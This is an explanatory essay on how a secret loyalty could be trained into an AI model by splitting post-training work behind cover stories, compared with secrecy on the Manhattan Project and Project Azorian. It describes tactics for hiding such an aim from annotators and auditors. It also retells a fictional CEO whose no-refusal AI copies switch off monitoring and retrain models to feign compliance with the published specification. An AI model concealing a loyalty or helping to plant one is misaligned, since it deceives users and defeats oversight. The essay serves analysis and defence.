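# How a hidden AI training objective could be disguised as routine work

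## Hidden training aims, need-to-know and cover stories

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities and behavior from training. At a large AI company, many people work on that training, including many outside contractors. Some write sample answers, while others assemble data or run tests. Few of them have any say in what the finished model is for.

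This division of labour is harmless in itself, but it might let a company hide a training aim from its own staff. Suppose the leaders of an AI company secretly wanted a model to favour one person. They would need work from staff who might refuse, or talk to a journalist, if they understood its purpose. Could the leaders split the work into tasks that each look routine, so that many people help train the model towards the hidden aim without knowing it?

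A *covert objective* here means an aim that someone builds into a model's training and conceals from users and most of those who do the work. The kind that worries researchers most is a *secret loyalty*. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor, called the *principal*, could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party.

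By that definition, a secret loyalty needs both a principal and concealment. A model that flatters everyone or leans to one side in politics may have a serious fault, but it has no principal. If a company published a rule that its model defers to the founder, the loyalty would be overt. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties. A secret loyalty escapes all three because outsiders don't know it exists.

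In intelligence work, a person is *witting* if they know the real purpose of the work they contribute to, and *unwitting* if they do not. The practical question about any disguised project is how many people must be witting for it to run.

### Post-training, and what each person in it can see

Training has two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no settled character. The later stages, called *post-training*, use example answers, ratings and rewards to shape how the model behaves.

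Training a model's behaviour usually starts from a written specification, often called a model spec. It covers, for example, how the model should handle a medical question, when it should refuse, and how it should treat a disputed political subject. Staff turn this into working guidelines. *Annotators* then write good answers to sample questions, and the company trains the model to imitate those answers. Annotators are the people, often contractors, who write, label or rate training data.

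Imitation only goes so far, so the next stage collects *preference data*: records of which of two or more model answers a rater judged better. Engineers use these records to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard method the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers to the same question yield a predicted probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

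If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that raters choose A about 73% of the time, and with a two-point gap about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The main model then answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies also use other sources of reward, such as an automatic check that code runs, or another AI system with a written marking scheme. Evaluators then test the result, and the cycle repeats.

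The reward model is trained on all the annotators' choices, but each annotator sees only a small part of the data. In a hypothetical project, forty annotators each judge 500 pairs of answers, and 3% of the pairs concern one company. That makes 600 pairs out of 20,000, but only about fifteen for each annotator, scattered through weeks of questions on recipes and tax forms. Someone who sorted the whole set by company could spot a slant in those 600 fairly quickly, but an annotator who had seen only fifteen would have very little evidence of it.

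An annotator normally sees a guideline, a queue of questions and answers, and perhaps a sentence on why a rule exists. They don't see other people's queues or how much weight the company later gives to the data. Annotators who work through a staffing firm may not even know which company the work is for.

A data engineer has a much wider view and can inspect the files, their sources and sizes, the filters, and the proportions in which the company mixes them. The engineer could find the pattern there but has no particular reason to look for it, because the job is to find duplicates, broken records and test questions that have leaked into the training set. The engineer will often trust a folder's name to describe its contents and read no more than a sample.

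Evaluators see the model's behaviour, which matters most, but only through tests that somebody chose, and they often cannot see the training data that produced it. Tests with no questions about the principal will not reveal a loyalty to the principal.

The people best placed to combine these views are the few who choose the data sets for a training run, set their proportions, and decide who writes the specification. A disguised project could probably hide its aim from most others, but it is much more doubtful that it could hide it from these few.

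Companies have legitimate reasons for limiting what each employee sees. *Need-to-know* means that people learn only what their own task requires. *Compartmentalization* means dividing a project so that each group sees its own part and few people see the whole. An AI company that fears spies or rivals will practise both, so neither is evidence of a hidden aim. An executive with a hidden aim would also not need to introduce unusual secrecy, because much of the secrecy would already be in place.

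Post-training is the natural place for an insider to act. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with models, compares it with planting text on the public web for a company to pick up in pre-training. Outsiders can do that, but they cannot control whether their text survives filtering or has the effect they want. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so corrupting it generally takes inside access. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than they vet web text, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

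### Three ways to hide a purpose

Someone hiding a training aim can keep the people working on it unaware by telling them nothing, something false, or only part of the truth.

"Brand safety" is an advertising term for keeping a company's name away from material that would embarrass it. The chief executive of an AI company might want its model to steer users away from criticism of his other businesses. Annotators could then receive a task labelled "brand safety" that tells them to prefer the answer that "avoids unproven allegations" whenever a question concerns a name on an attached list.

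One method is to withhold the purpose. The guideline contains the rule and the list but no reason for either, and an annotator who asks is told that the client does not discuss its policies. Nobody has lied. Annotators follow unexplained rules all day, so they will most likely assume the reason is harmless. The weakness is that the missing explanation is obvious, and a persistent person can keep asking about it.

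The guideline could instead *give a false purpose*, saying that advertisers asked for the list when none did. This is a *cover story* in the strict sense, a false but plausible account of what a piece of work is for. It satisfies curiosity better than silence does. But somebody had to make it up, so at least one person knows it is false, and a call to the advertising department could disprove it. The team leader who passes it on may sincerely believe it, which makes it more convincing, but the leader's sincerity is then no evidence that it is true.

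The guideline can give a *true but incomplete purpose*. It states that the company has received complaints about defamation and wants fewer of them, which the lawyers will confirm. It leaves out that the chief executive chose the names, and that the list covers his businesses and none of their competitors. Strictly, this is not a cover story, because nothing in it is false. An auditor who checks only whether the stated reason is genuine will catch the story about the advertisers but pass the one about defamation. To detect the hidden aim, the auditor also has to ask who is missing from the list.

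The same list could also have an innocent origin, such as a nervous legal department that drew it up after a bad week and started with the companies whose managers complained loudest. The honest and dishonest versions would look identical to an annotator, so an annotator's silence is only weak evidence that the list was innocent.

### Why executives are unusually well placed

Of the several kinds of attacker who might corrupt a model, Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely and insiders moderately likely. Among insiders, they single out executives because senior leaders can often override security controls and can justify unusual access as a business need. Executives may also be able to influence the internal reviews that would otherwise catch them.

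A junior engineer who asks for access to a training system outside their own project has to give a business reason, and a colleague will weigh it. A chief executive who makes the same request can rely mostly on rank instead of a convincing cover story, because the colleague knows the executive can dismiss them.

Banerjee and Aarne point out, however, that junior researchers and engineers work directly with the data and the training code, and that what they do attracts less notice in the organisation than what an executive does. People would talk if a chief executive suddenly began editing training data. So an executive who wants a covert objective has the authority but must get someone else to do the work. Need-to-know rules and cover stories are ways to do this without revealing the work's purpose.

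Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, also treats leaders within AI projects as the greatest source of secret loyalties, especially where they have replaced employees with AI systems that obey only them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that senior executives and technical leads can use versions of the model that never refuse a request, and that their jobs will be among the last to be automated. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the writers cite one another and thank one another for comments, and all reason about what executives could do without a case of an executive doing it.

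The law is also unsettled. If no foreign government is involved, Banerjee and Aarne think American prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers. As far as they know, no court has decided whether it applies to an employee who corrupts a model using access the company granted.

### A fictional chief executive and an insider-threat investigation

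The most detailed account of such a scheme is fictional. Kastner's *How an AI Company CEO Could Quietly Take Over the World* appeared in October 2025 on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenarios. It follows the head of an imaginary company, OpenBrain, in the summer of 2027, when AI systems already do most of the company's research. The chief executive fears that the government will push him aside, and he wonders whether he could make the company's models loyal to himself. He lacks the technical skill and does not dare ask an engineer, so he asks a version of an AI model that refuses no requests and keeps no record of the conversation.

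The model reports that it could do the job with a team of copies if it had access to certain databases and computing clusters and if somebody switched off some of the monitoring. The executive has quietly collected many of the permissions already, but he needs other people for the rest. The company has recently discovered Chinese spies, and he tells a few compliant employees on the security and alignment teams that he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats, meaning staff who might betray the company. They grant the access. The copies then retrain the company's models on data they have corrupted, and the next model appears to follow the published specification while serving him.

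Unlike "brand safety", this cover story explains why the work must be secret. An employee who might have mentioned an odd request to a colleague over lunch now has a reason to keep quiet, because that colleague could be the spy. Spies really had been discovered, so part of the cover story would also hold up if someone checked it. In the story, the teams already don't talk much to each other because they fear spies. Kastner adds that a more mature company would probably have had better security, including limits on the chief executive's access and a rule that several people must approve a request like his.

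The scenario rests on four assumptions, all of them stated:

- developers can give AI systems the goals they intend;
- nobody can confidently check what goals an AI system has;
- one company in one country has a commanding lead;
- its chief executive wants power and takes the opportunity.

Kastner concedes that the first two conflict, since a developer who cannot inspect a model's goals will have trouble knowing whether training instilled the right ones. Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, if AI systems do not take over by themselves. Those figures are guesses, and they cover every route to that outcome, not only the fake investigation.

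The story is also of limited use for understanding unwitting labour, because the deceived employees do not train anything. They provide some access, and the AI copies do the rest. Kastner avoids the hard problem of keeping a large human workforce unaware of what it is working on by supposing that AIs have replaced that workforce.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers what the companies have disclosed about how much of their work AI now does. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code it merges. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) now supply reward signals in post-training runs, a job that human raters used to do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Senior staff still make the large decisions, such as whether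 to release a model. The figures come from voluntary reports by companies that count in different ways, and the paper is concerned with AI systems that have bad goals of their own, not with scheming executives. Still, each rating task that passes from a contractor to a machine removes a person who might have asked what the task was for.

However, an executive who hands the work to AI systems has to tell them what he wants. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats these instructions as the weak point of the scheme. They must be in something close to ordinary language and specific enough to act on, so a company that monitors what its staff ask its models to do has a good chance of catching them. The defender therefore needs to watch the humans, which is easier than watching the AI systems. The argument seems sound, but it depends on logs of these requests existing and on somebody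 other than the executive reading them. Kastner's chief executive succeeds because there were no logs of his requests.

### Whether it has happened

News searches in autumn 2026 found no confirmed case of a company training a covert loyalty into a model under a false label. Such cases may still have happened, because a successful scheme would not have reached the news.

The closest cases to a hidden training aim are different in kind. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this as unintended. In June 2026, Devin Kim, who had led work on post-training research tools at xAI, sued over his dismissal. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim alleges that xAI fired him for repeatedly warning of missing safeguards and of bias in Grok. Neither xAI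 nor its parent SpaceX had formally commented when the article appeared. These are one side's claims, and even if all of them are true, they describe neglect that an engineer could see and object to, not an aim hidden from the people doing the training.

There is not yet evidence from the AI industry of how many people a disguised objective can deceive, or for how long. Governments and older industries have tried to hide the purpose of work from the people doing it, in one case from a workforce the size of a city.

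## What workers on the Manhattan Project knew

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves took charge of it in September 1942. Many of its workers did not learn what they had been making until August 1945, when they heard the news about Hiroshima.

The project shows how much need-to-know rules can hide from a very large workforce. It is less useful as an example of cover stories, because the workers knew from the start that they were doing secret war work, and for the most part nobody gave them a false account of it.

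### How Groves divided the project

Groves's sites were far apart, and each had its own job. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. Scientists at several universities, including Chicago and Berkeley, did supporting research.

Groves applied the need-to-know rule to everyone, including members of Congress, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history from the National Counterintelligence Center. Managers had to organise employees into small teams where possible, and no team could inspect or discuss another team's work.

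Guards checked passes at every site, and the colour of a badge showed how much its wearer was allowed to know. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, while the senior scientists and engineers who knew about the bomb wore white. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors.

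Drawings and purchase orders could also reveal the project's purpose, so the Army divided them. Staff broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person saw much of the whole. Manufacturers had to make the parts of an item in one place and assemble them in another. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers, which made it harder for any one of them to work out what the materials were for.

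Code words hid much of the rest. Los Alamos became Site Y, plutonium became 94, and the physicist Arthur Compton became A. H. Comas. At Oak Ridge even the word "uranium" was secret, and chemists had to say "Tuballoy". The project's own name was deliberately dull. The Army names its engineer districts after places, and the first headquarters were in New York, so the project became the Manhattan Engineer District. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, notes that Groves preferred this name to an earlier, less bland one, "Development of Substitute Materials".

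The secrecy extended to senior public officials. In July 1943 an Army lieutenant officially notified the governor of Tennessee that the federal government had taken nearly 60,000 acres of his state. Ray Smith, a historian of the Oak Ridge plants, writes that even then nobody told the governor why.

### How many people knew

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in the summer of 1944, and by the end of 1946 it had hired about 610,000. Both numbers, which Wellerstein takes from a once-secret report on the project's personnel, are used for the size of the workforce, and both are right. They differ because of turnover, as about 20% of the construction workers at Hanford and 17% of those at Oak Ridge left in an average month.

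Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. The estimate is based on an assumed steady rate of replacement and counts hires, so a worker who left and came back may be counted twice. If it is roughly right, well over 300,000 people quit or lost their jobs while the project was still secret. Any of them could have talked, but most had worked in construction and knew very little about the project that they could reveal.

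It is much harder to say how many people knew the purpose, and nobody seems to have made a reliable count. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight* on why people joined says only that project officials and top scientists knew, and that the vast majority of workers did not. Wellerstein puts employment at Los Alamos and its related operations at a couple of thousand at most. If all of those people had known and nobody else had, less than 2% of the peak workforce would have known. Neither assumption is true, since some junior staff at Los Alamos knew nothing at first and senior people elsewhere knew a good deal. A reasonable guess is that a few per cent knew.

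Many workers knew only part of what the project was doing. One engineer at Oak Ridge, in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, recalled knowing that his work was to separate uranium-235 but not understanding the overall picture. A well-read physicist with that knowledge could have worked out what the uranium was for in an afternoon, but a bricklayer could not have.

### A calutron operator's job

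Gladys Evans grew up in Sweetwater, Tennessee, about fifty miles from Oak Ridge. She worked in a hardware store whose owner displayed photographs of local men who had gone to war. When one of them died, his family came for the picture and she had to take it down. She wanted to help and had heard there was a war plant near Oak Ridge. She described what followed in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Gladys Evans’ Interview*, dated 2005.

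She started in March 1944. Recruits waited in a training room they called "the Bullpen", where instructors gave them small tests and spoke mostly about security. The penalty for talking was jail and a $10,000 fine, which seemed like a million to her. After some office work, she became an operator at the Y-12 plant, where 22,000 employees worked with 1,152 machines called calutrons.

A calutron separates the rare uranium-235, which a bomb needs, from the far more common uranium-238. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Y-12 Plant*, the machine turns a uranium compound into vapour, gives the particles an electric charge and sends them through a strong magnetic field, which bends their path into a half-circle. Heavier particles follow a slightly wider curve, so the two streams end up about a quarter of an inch apart and drop into separate pockets.

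Evans knew none of this. She stood at a panel about ten feet tall and turned the controls to raise the needles on its four or six gauges. A higher needle meant more production. If she pushed it too far, the machine "popped off" and she had to work every gauge back up, which took up to five minutes. A serious failure lit a blue high-voltage light and brought the foreman and the shift supervisor. About every hour she wrote down her production, and clerks in another department added it up. When the interviewer asked whether anyone had given her a name, or even a code word, for what she was producing, she said, "They didn't tell you anything."

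The operator did not need to know what her machine was doing, because its panel had turned a hard physics problem into a task that a careful person could learn quickly. The needle showed at once whether an adjustment had helped. A troubleshooter handled faults she could not fix, and the hourly figures would reveal anyone who slacked off. Theodore Rockwell, an engineer at the plant, recalls in the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"* that only people with doctorates had run such machines at Berkeley. When a scientist at Oak Ridge tried to improve an operator's settings, he made the output worse, and she had to correct it. Oak Ridge Today (2018), drawing on the Department of Energy, reports that the young women beat a group of scientists in a contest. When something went wrong, the scientists kept trying to find the cause, while the operators called a supervisor.

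Late in the war, Evans's supervisors let her look through a small window at what she was making. She saw a faint ray, something like a rainbow, and could not imagine how it could produce anything.

Training a language model differs in an important way, because annotators read questions and answers in plain English, whereas a calutron operator could watch her needle for a year and learn nothing about bombs. If a guideline keeps favouring one company, the company's name appears on the annotator's screen. An annotator may see too few examples to notice the slant, as in the hypothetical project with forty annotators, but can understand the examples they do see.

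### Silence, and one false story

Evans's account is a nearly pure case of withheld purpose. Gladys Owens, another operator, remembered the same treatment. According to Wikipedia's *Calutron Girls*, a manager told her group that he could train them to do what was needed but could not tell them what they were doing.

However, Y-12 was also the one plant where officials are known to have used a cover story. The National Counterintelligence Center records that they gave workers there a "plausible but inaccurate and misleading explanation" of the process and the product. Rockwell recalled that operators were told their product was a kind of catalyst with an important part to play in the war. Some groups may have heard the story while others heard nothing, or Evans may have forgotten it after sixty years. The story Rockwell recalled was false only in calling the product a catalyst, since the work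 really was important to the war.

Elsewhere, officials mostly relied on silence and the workers' trust. They could not tell workers what the secret was, so they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front when asking them to keep it. Bill Wilcox, a chemist, took his job after asking at the interview what he would be working on and being told, "Secret! Secret, secret, secret!"

The workers didn't know what they were making, but they knew who wanted it and roughly what for. They had agreed to help their own government win a war, and making an atomic bomb, though surprising, was within what they had signed up for. Unlike Evans, people who train a secretly loyal model would not know whose side they were on. The Manhattan Project is therefore strong evidence that a huge workforce will do careful work without an explanation, but weak evidence about whether people can be kept at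 work that they would refuse to do if they understood it.

### What ignorance cost in time and safety

Scientists seem to have disliked the rules much more than the operators did. A physicist often does not know in advance which facts will matter to a problem, so a rule that allows only the necessary facts is hard to apply. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted on weekly colloquia where scientists with white badges could discuss the whole problem. Groves accepted them, but the scientists could not speak as openly with people outside Los Alamos. In June 1943 he, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed in detail on what Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory could tell each other, and named the people who could share it. For the most sensitive matters, someone had to visit Chicago in person.

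Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first pressed for an American bomb project, told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed it by eighteen months. He thought nobody realised early enough that the plants could make uranium-235 in sufficient quantity, because the people who each knew half of the answer were in different compartments. Edward Condon, who left Los Alamos after about a month, compared the policy to doing a very hard job with "three hands tied behind your back". James Franck conceded in September 1945 that the Army had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but he thought this had wasted a great deal of talent and time.

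Groves, by contrast, believed that compartmentalization improved efficiency because it made people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. Neither his claim nor Szilard's figure of eighteen months can be tested, and both men had an interest in the question, so their claims are little more than opinions.

Goldberg (1995) argues in *Groves and the Scientists* that histories of the project have emphasized the brilliance of the scientists at Los Alamos, whereas Groves understood that their work was only one of many critical parts. This suggests that the loudest complaints came from the people Groves's secrecy rules burdened most, and that the rules probably hindered work much less in building and running plants, which made up most of the project. It doesn't show that the rules made the physicists faster. Some scientists had also supported secrecy themselves. Refugee physicists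 proposed withholding papers on uranium fission in 1939, before the Army was involved.

The most vivid stories about the problems ignorance caused come from one man, Richard Feynman, who was a junior physicist at Los Alamos and later became famous. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he tells them as comedy, with himself as the hero. They are recollections, and the dialogue in particular is not a reliable record.

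The first concerns safety at Oak Ridge. If too much uranium-235 is in one place, a chain reaction can start and kill the people nearby. Feynman says the Army knew roughly how much metal a bomb would need and was confident that the plant would never hold that much. But the Army did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so a much smaller amount is dangerous in solution. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution around. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and had no idea that it could be a problem.

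Oppenheimer then sent Feynman to inspect the plant. Feynman found that workers had stacked boxes in one room without accounting for the boxes on the other side of the wall. An officer wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules without understanding how they worked, and that Los Alamos would accept no responsibility for the plant unless the staff were taught the physics. A colonel thought it over for five minutes and agreed. The National Park Service confirms that Feynman went to Oak Ridge to help with safety, but it does not confirm the rest of the story.

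The danger from the boxes was hard for workers to see because each room could have been safe by itself, and the danger came from the two together. To recognize it, someone had to know both what was in each room and how neutrons behave, and the project's rules kept those two kinds of knowledge at different sites.

Feynman's other story is about the IBM punched-card machines that Los Alamos used to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. The Army picked clever young men with engineering ability to run them, but didn't tell them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Feynman took over the group, and Oppenheimer got special permission for him to explain the work. The men were delighted to learn that they were fighting the war. They began to work at night without supervision, invented better methods, and finished nine problems in the next three months.

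That is nine times the earlier rate, and Feynman credits the whole increase to telling the men the purpose of their work. But other things had changed too. His predecessor had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone. The group also began to run two or three problems at once, using cards of different colours. Some of these improvements may have come from men who now understood the work, so the causes can't be separated. Still, such a large speed-up is hard to explain if knowing the purpose made no difference.

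Evans could do her job well without understanding it because she could see from a needle whether she was succeeding. The men with the cards had no such gauge, and only someone who understood their work would think of many of the ways to improve it. Much of the work of training an AI model is more like theirs. Oppenheimer could also restore his staff's enthusiasm by telling them the truth, but a leader with a covert objective could do that only if the staff would like the truth.

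### Rumours and correct guesses

A project this large could not be invisible. Security staff asked the scientists leaving Princeton for Los Alamos not to buy their train tickets at the small local station, where so many tickets to Albuquerque would attract attention. Feynman assumed everyone else would obey and bought his there. The man at the counter said, "Oh, so all this stuff is for you!" The scientists had been shipping crates of equipment to Albuquerque through the same station for weeks.

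Newspapers were a larger worry. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium and related subjects. Compliance was voluntary, and Groves had feared that such a request might do more harm than good. Later that year several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft service, who had correctly said that Oak Ridge was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. Censors had the story withdrawn before it spread far.

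The worst slip came in March 1944, when John Raper of the *Cleveland Press* went on holiday to New Mexico. His resulting article, which Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data reproduces, described a forbidden city directed by a "2nd Einstein". Raper had no source inside the laboratory and put the story together from rumours in Santa Fe, as Wellerstein explained in an interview with WQXR.

On 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, the *New York Times* reported that the head of the Office of Censorship had called the bomb the war's best-kept single secret. The History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* contrasts this with Wellerstein's view that Army work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. The project's own records partly support him. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More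 Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, which draws on the declassified official history, counts more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures. Most leaks that the security staff uncovered came from carelessness or ignorance, and an investigation does not prove that anything important got out. People did talk, but the secret survived because most of the talk was fragmentary and wartime editors who came across the fragments were willing to leave them alone.

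Groves had to let some members of Congress know about the project to get it funded. At first he could pay for it out of general Army funds, but for the 1945 budget year he needed at least $600 million, which Congress would have to approve. In February 1944 the Secretary of War and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and in June four senators received the same briefing. All seven promised to get the money approved without a debate on what it was for. Most of their colleagues accepted their word, but Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who had heard rumours of waste, threatened in February 1945 to object to the funding. He dropped his objection only in return for a visit to some of the project's installations. That May he and four other members of the House toured Oak Ridge.

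### Spies who knew the purpose

Soviet intelligence had sources who understood the work, so it did not have to rely on fragments. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed the Soviet Union a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the laboratory, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant there, also gave it information. Fuchs used his car to carry secrets to Santa Fe, and once lent it to Feynman, who lived in the same dormitory.

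Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", but its record against spies was poor at Los Alamos, where it mattered most. Army investigators and the FBI identified people passing information from Berkeley and Chicago, and the laboratories dismissed them. But *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Groves's security forces caught no spy at Los Alamos, although they tapped phones and read mail. They didn't know what they had missed. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, from the Federation of American Scientists, brought to light a page of a 1944 internal history expressing confidence that prompt action had stopped any substantial loss of information.

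Need-to-know rules could not have stopped Fuchs entirely, because his work required the secrets he gave away. The same is true of anyone whose help a secret project cannot do without. Groves could not guarantee the loyalty of such people, though he could limit their number and have them watched.

Yet the spies did not expose the project to the people working on it, because they reported to a foreign government that had its own reasons to keep quiet. Fuchs could give away much of the design while Evans went on turning her controls. She had told her husband that they would read about the project in the newspaper one day, and that was how she learned it had been building an atomic bomb, though she did not know what an atomic bomb was.

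## The Glomar Explorer and its deep-sea mining cover

In the early 1970s, thousands of Americans built a ship for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which wanted to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Most workers on the Manhattan Project had no explanation of their work, but the people who built this ship had a detailed but false one. They believed that the billionaire Howard Hughes was going to use it to mine the floor of the Pacific.

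The submarine, K-129, sank in March 1968 about 1,560 miles northwest of Hawaii, with its whole crew and three nuclear missiles. The Soviet navy searched for it and gave up, but the US Navy found the wreck at a depth of 16,500 feet. *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) summarises the CIA's declassified history of what followed, written by a participant. In July 1969 the agency set up a special staff to plan the recovery, under the code name Azorian. A month later the agency's director restricted all information about the staff's work to a security compartment named "Jennifer". By October 1970 the engineers had concluded that the only workable method was to lift the wreck on a long string of steel pipe from a purpose-built ship.

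The CIA needed an explanation that a suspicious stranger would accept, because saying nothing would not have protected this plan. Guards could keep strangers out of a plant in Tennessee, but anyone could see a ship more than 600 feet long sitting over one spot in the open ocean, and Soviet ships were likely to come and look.

### Why the mining story was believable

The cover was mining manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps of ore that lie on parts of the deep seabed. According to a May 1974 memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, quoted in Gizmodo's *That Time The CIA And Howard Hughes Tried To Steal A Soviet Submarine*, this cover was chosen because ocean mining was in its infancy and might be very profitable. The memo added that no company seemed to have committed to developing the hardware, so nobody had a standard for judging whether Hughes's equipment looked right.

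Hughes himself was the second reason. He had the money, he habitually worked in secret, and he was so eccentric that press reports about him ranged, in the memo's words, "from the truth to utter fiction". Marine Technology Magazine (2025) adds that his company was private and had no shareholders, so nobody outside it was entitled to ask when the mine would make a profit. He agreed in November 1970 to lend his name and took no other part in the project.

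The equipment also fitted the cover story. A mining ship of this kind would lower a machine to the seabed on a long pipe, fill it with nodules and pull it up. The CIA's ship had to lift a submarine with a claw lowered the same way. Both jobs required a tall derrick, a very strong pipe and a large opening in the bottom of the hull, known as a moon pool. An engineer could therefore design much of the ship and see only features that mining would explain.

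The claw was harder to explain, because it had five arms on one side and three on the other to match the way the submarine lay. The CIA had it assembled inside a barge with a retractable roof. The barge could sink beneath the ship and deliver the claw through the moon pool, out of sight. Twenty-four vans of classified equipment went aboard in Long Beach, California, after the ship had left the yard that built it. The cover story therefore had to explain only what outsiders could see.

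Officials also had to disguise the payments. *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (Bennett, 2024) quotes an affidavit in which the CIA's finance director said that officials used intermediaries "to break the payor-payee chain". A supplier who traced the money would not have found the US Treasury.

The cover story's weak point was its economics. According to GeoGarage (2022), many people doubted that manganese could justify such an expensive ship. The shipyard expected it to cost more than $50 million, and perhaps nearly $100 million, when an average ship cost $12 million. If an ordinary mining company had owned the ship, those figures might have made people suspect another purpose. But people expected Hughes to spend money foolishly, so a bad business plan was believable coming from him.

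An AI company could meet similar conditions without someone like Howard Hughes. Its chief executive may not have to justify a data set to anyone outside. If no other company has published comparable data, an auditor also has no standard for what a normal "brand safety" project contains.

### What the builders and crew were told

Most of the people who designed and built the ship did not learn its purpose while they worked on it. Milgrom's *Submerged* (2020) follows several engineers at Global Marine, the offshore drilling company that designed the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. He counts 250 engineers, 20 purchasers and more than 3,000 production workers at the Sun shipyard in Chester, Pennsylvania. Neither he nor Aid and colleagues say how many people knew the ship's purpose, so any percentage would be a guess.

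Charles Canby, a young naval architect, was told to add the outsized moon pool. He thought the specifications odd but never questioned them. He later joined the crew as an ordinary seaman, still expecting to mine manganese, and learned the truth only after the ship reached Long Beach in September 1973. The CIA had to tell the crew then, because no cover story could explain a submarine in the moon pool. A secretly loyal model might never require such a disclosure, because the company could finish and release it without any of the staff seeing it act on that loyalty.

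John Hollett, another engineer, was let in on the secret because he took the cover story seriously. His job was to find customers for the mining technology, and the US Navy seemed an obvious one, but his enquiries brought him too close to the CIA's work. His boss reprimanded him severely, and then the agency decided it was safer to clear him. Its investigators, posing as representatives of the Hughes venture, asked his old friends and neighbours about his drinking, drug use and marriage. Several friends phoned him to ask why Howard Hughes was so interested in him.

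Steve Kemp never got clearance, apparently because he was well known for opposing President Nixon. He was too good to lose, so his colleagues kept him on the project but hid the truth from him. He took part in the sea trials, and when the chief architect, John Graham, became too ill to do inspections, Kemp did them for him. He noticed puzzling details, but they made sense only after the newspapers published the story, and he felt duped.

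Kemp's case is the best evidence here that a cover story can fool an expert who works close to the secret. He had the training to notice that something was odd, and he worked daily with people who knew why. But he already had a good enough explanation, and the colleagues he might have asked were protecting the cover story.

The officials who approved the project knew its purpose but did not at first know how much it would cost. In an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, ADST (2016), a former State Department official recalls that the CIA first presented it to the 40 Committee, which supervised covert operations, as a $28 million research programme. The committee approved it step by step until the cost reached between $300 million and $400 million. He thought members would have asked more questions if they had seen that figure at the start.

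In 1972 five senior defence officials who knew Azorian's real purpose, including the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended cancelling it because of its cost, its political risks and the doubtful value of what it might recover. That December, Nixon ordered it to continue. The officials had not objected to the deception itself, so the case offers little evidence of how insiders would respond to a purpose they thought wrong.

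### What happened when others believed the story

The CIA worked hard to make the mining venture look real. A public relations office fed stories to the press, and crewmen collected real nodules and posed on the dock with buckets of them. The CIA still has some of the props, which included a mailbag and the crew's overalls. Journalists unknowingly helped. *The Economist* wrote of a race to exploit minerals in the deep sea, and *New Scientist* reported that the ship could suck up 5,000 tons of ore a day.

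The cover story also entered a real political debate. The mining industry wanted Congress to protect its investments in case a treaty on the law of the sea went against it. In an article on that dispute, the Texas Observer (1974) reported that Hughes would go ahead with or without Congress's approval. Readers weighing the proposed law therefore had to consider a competitor that did not intend to mine.

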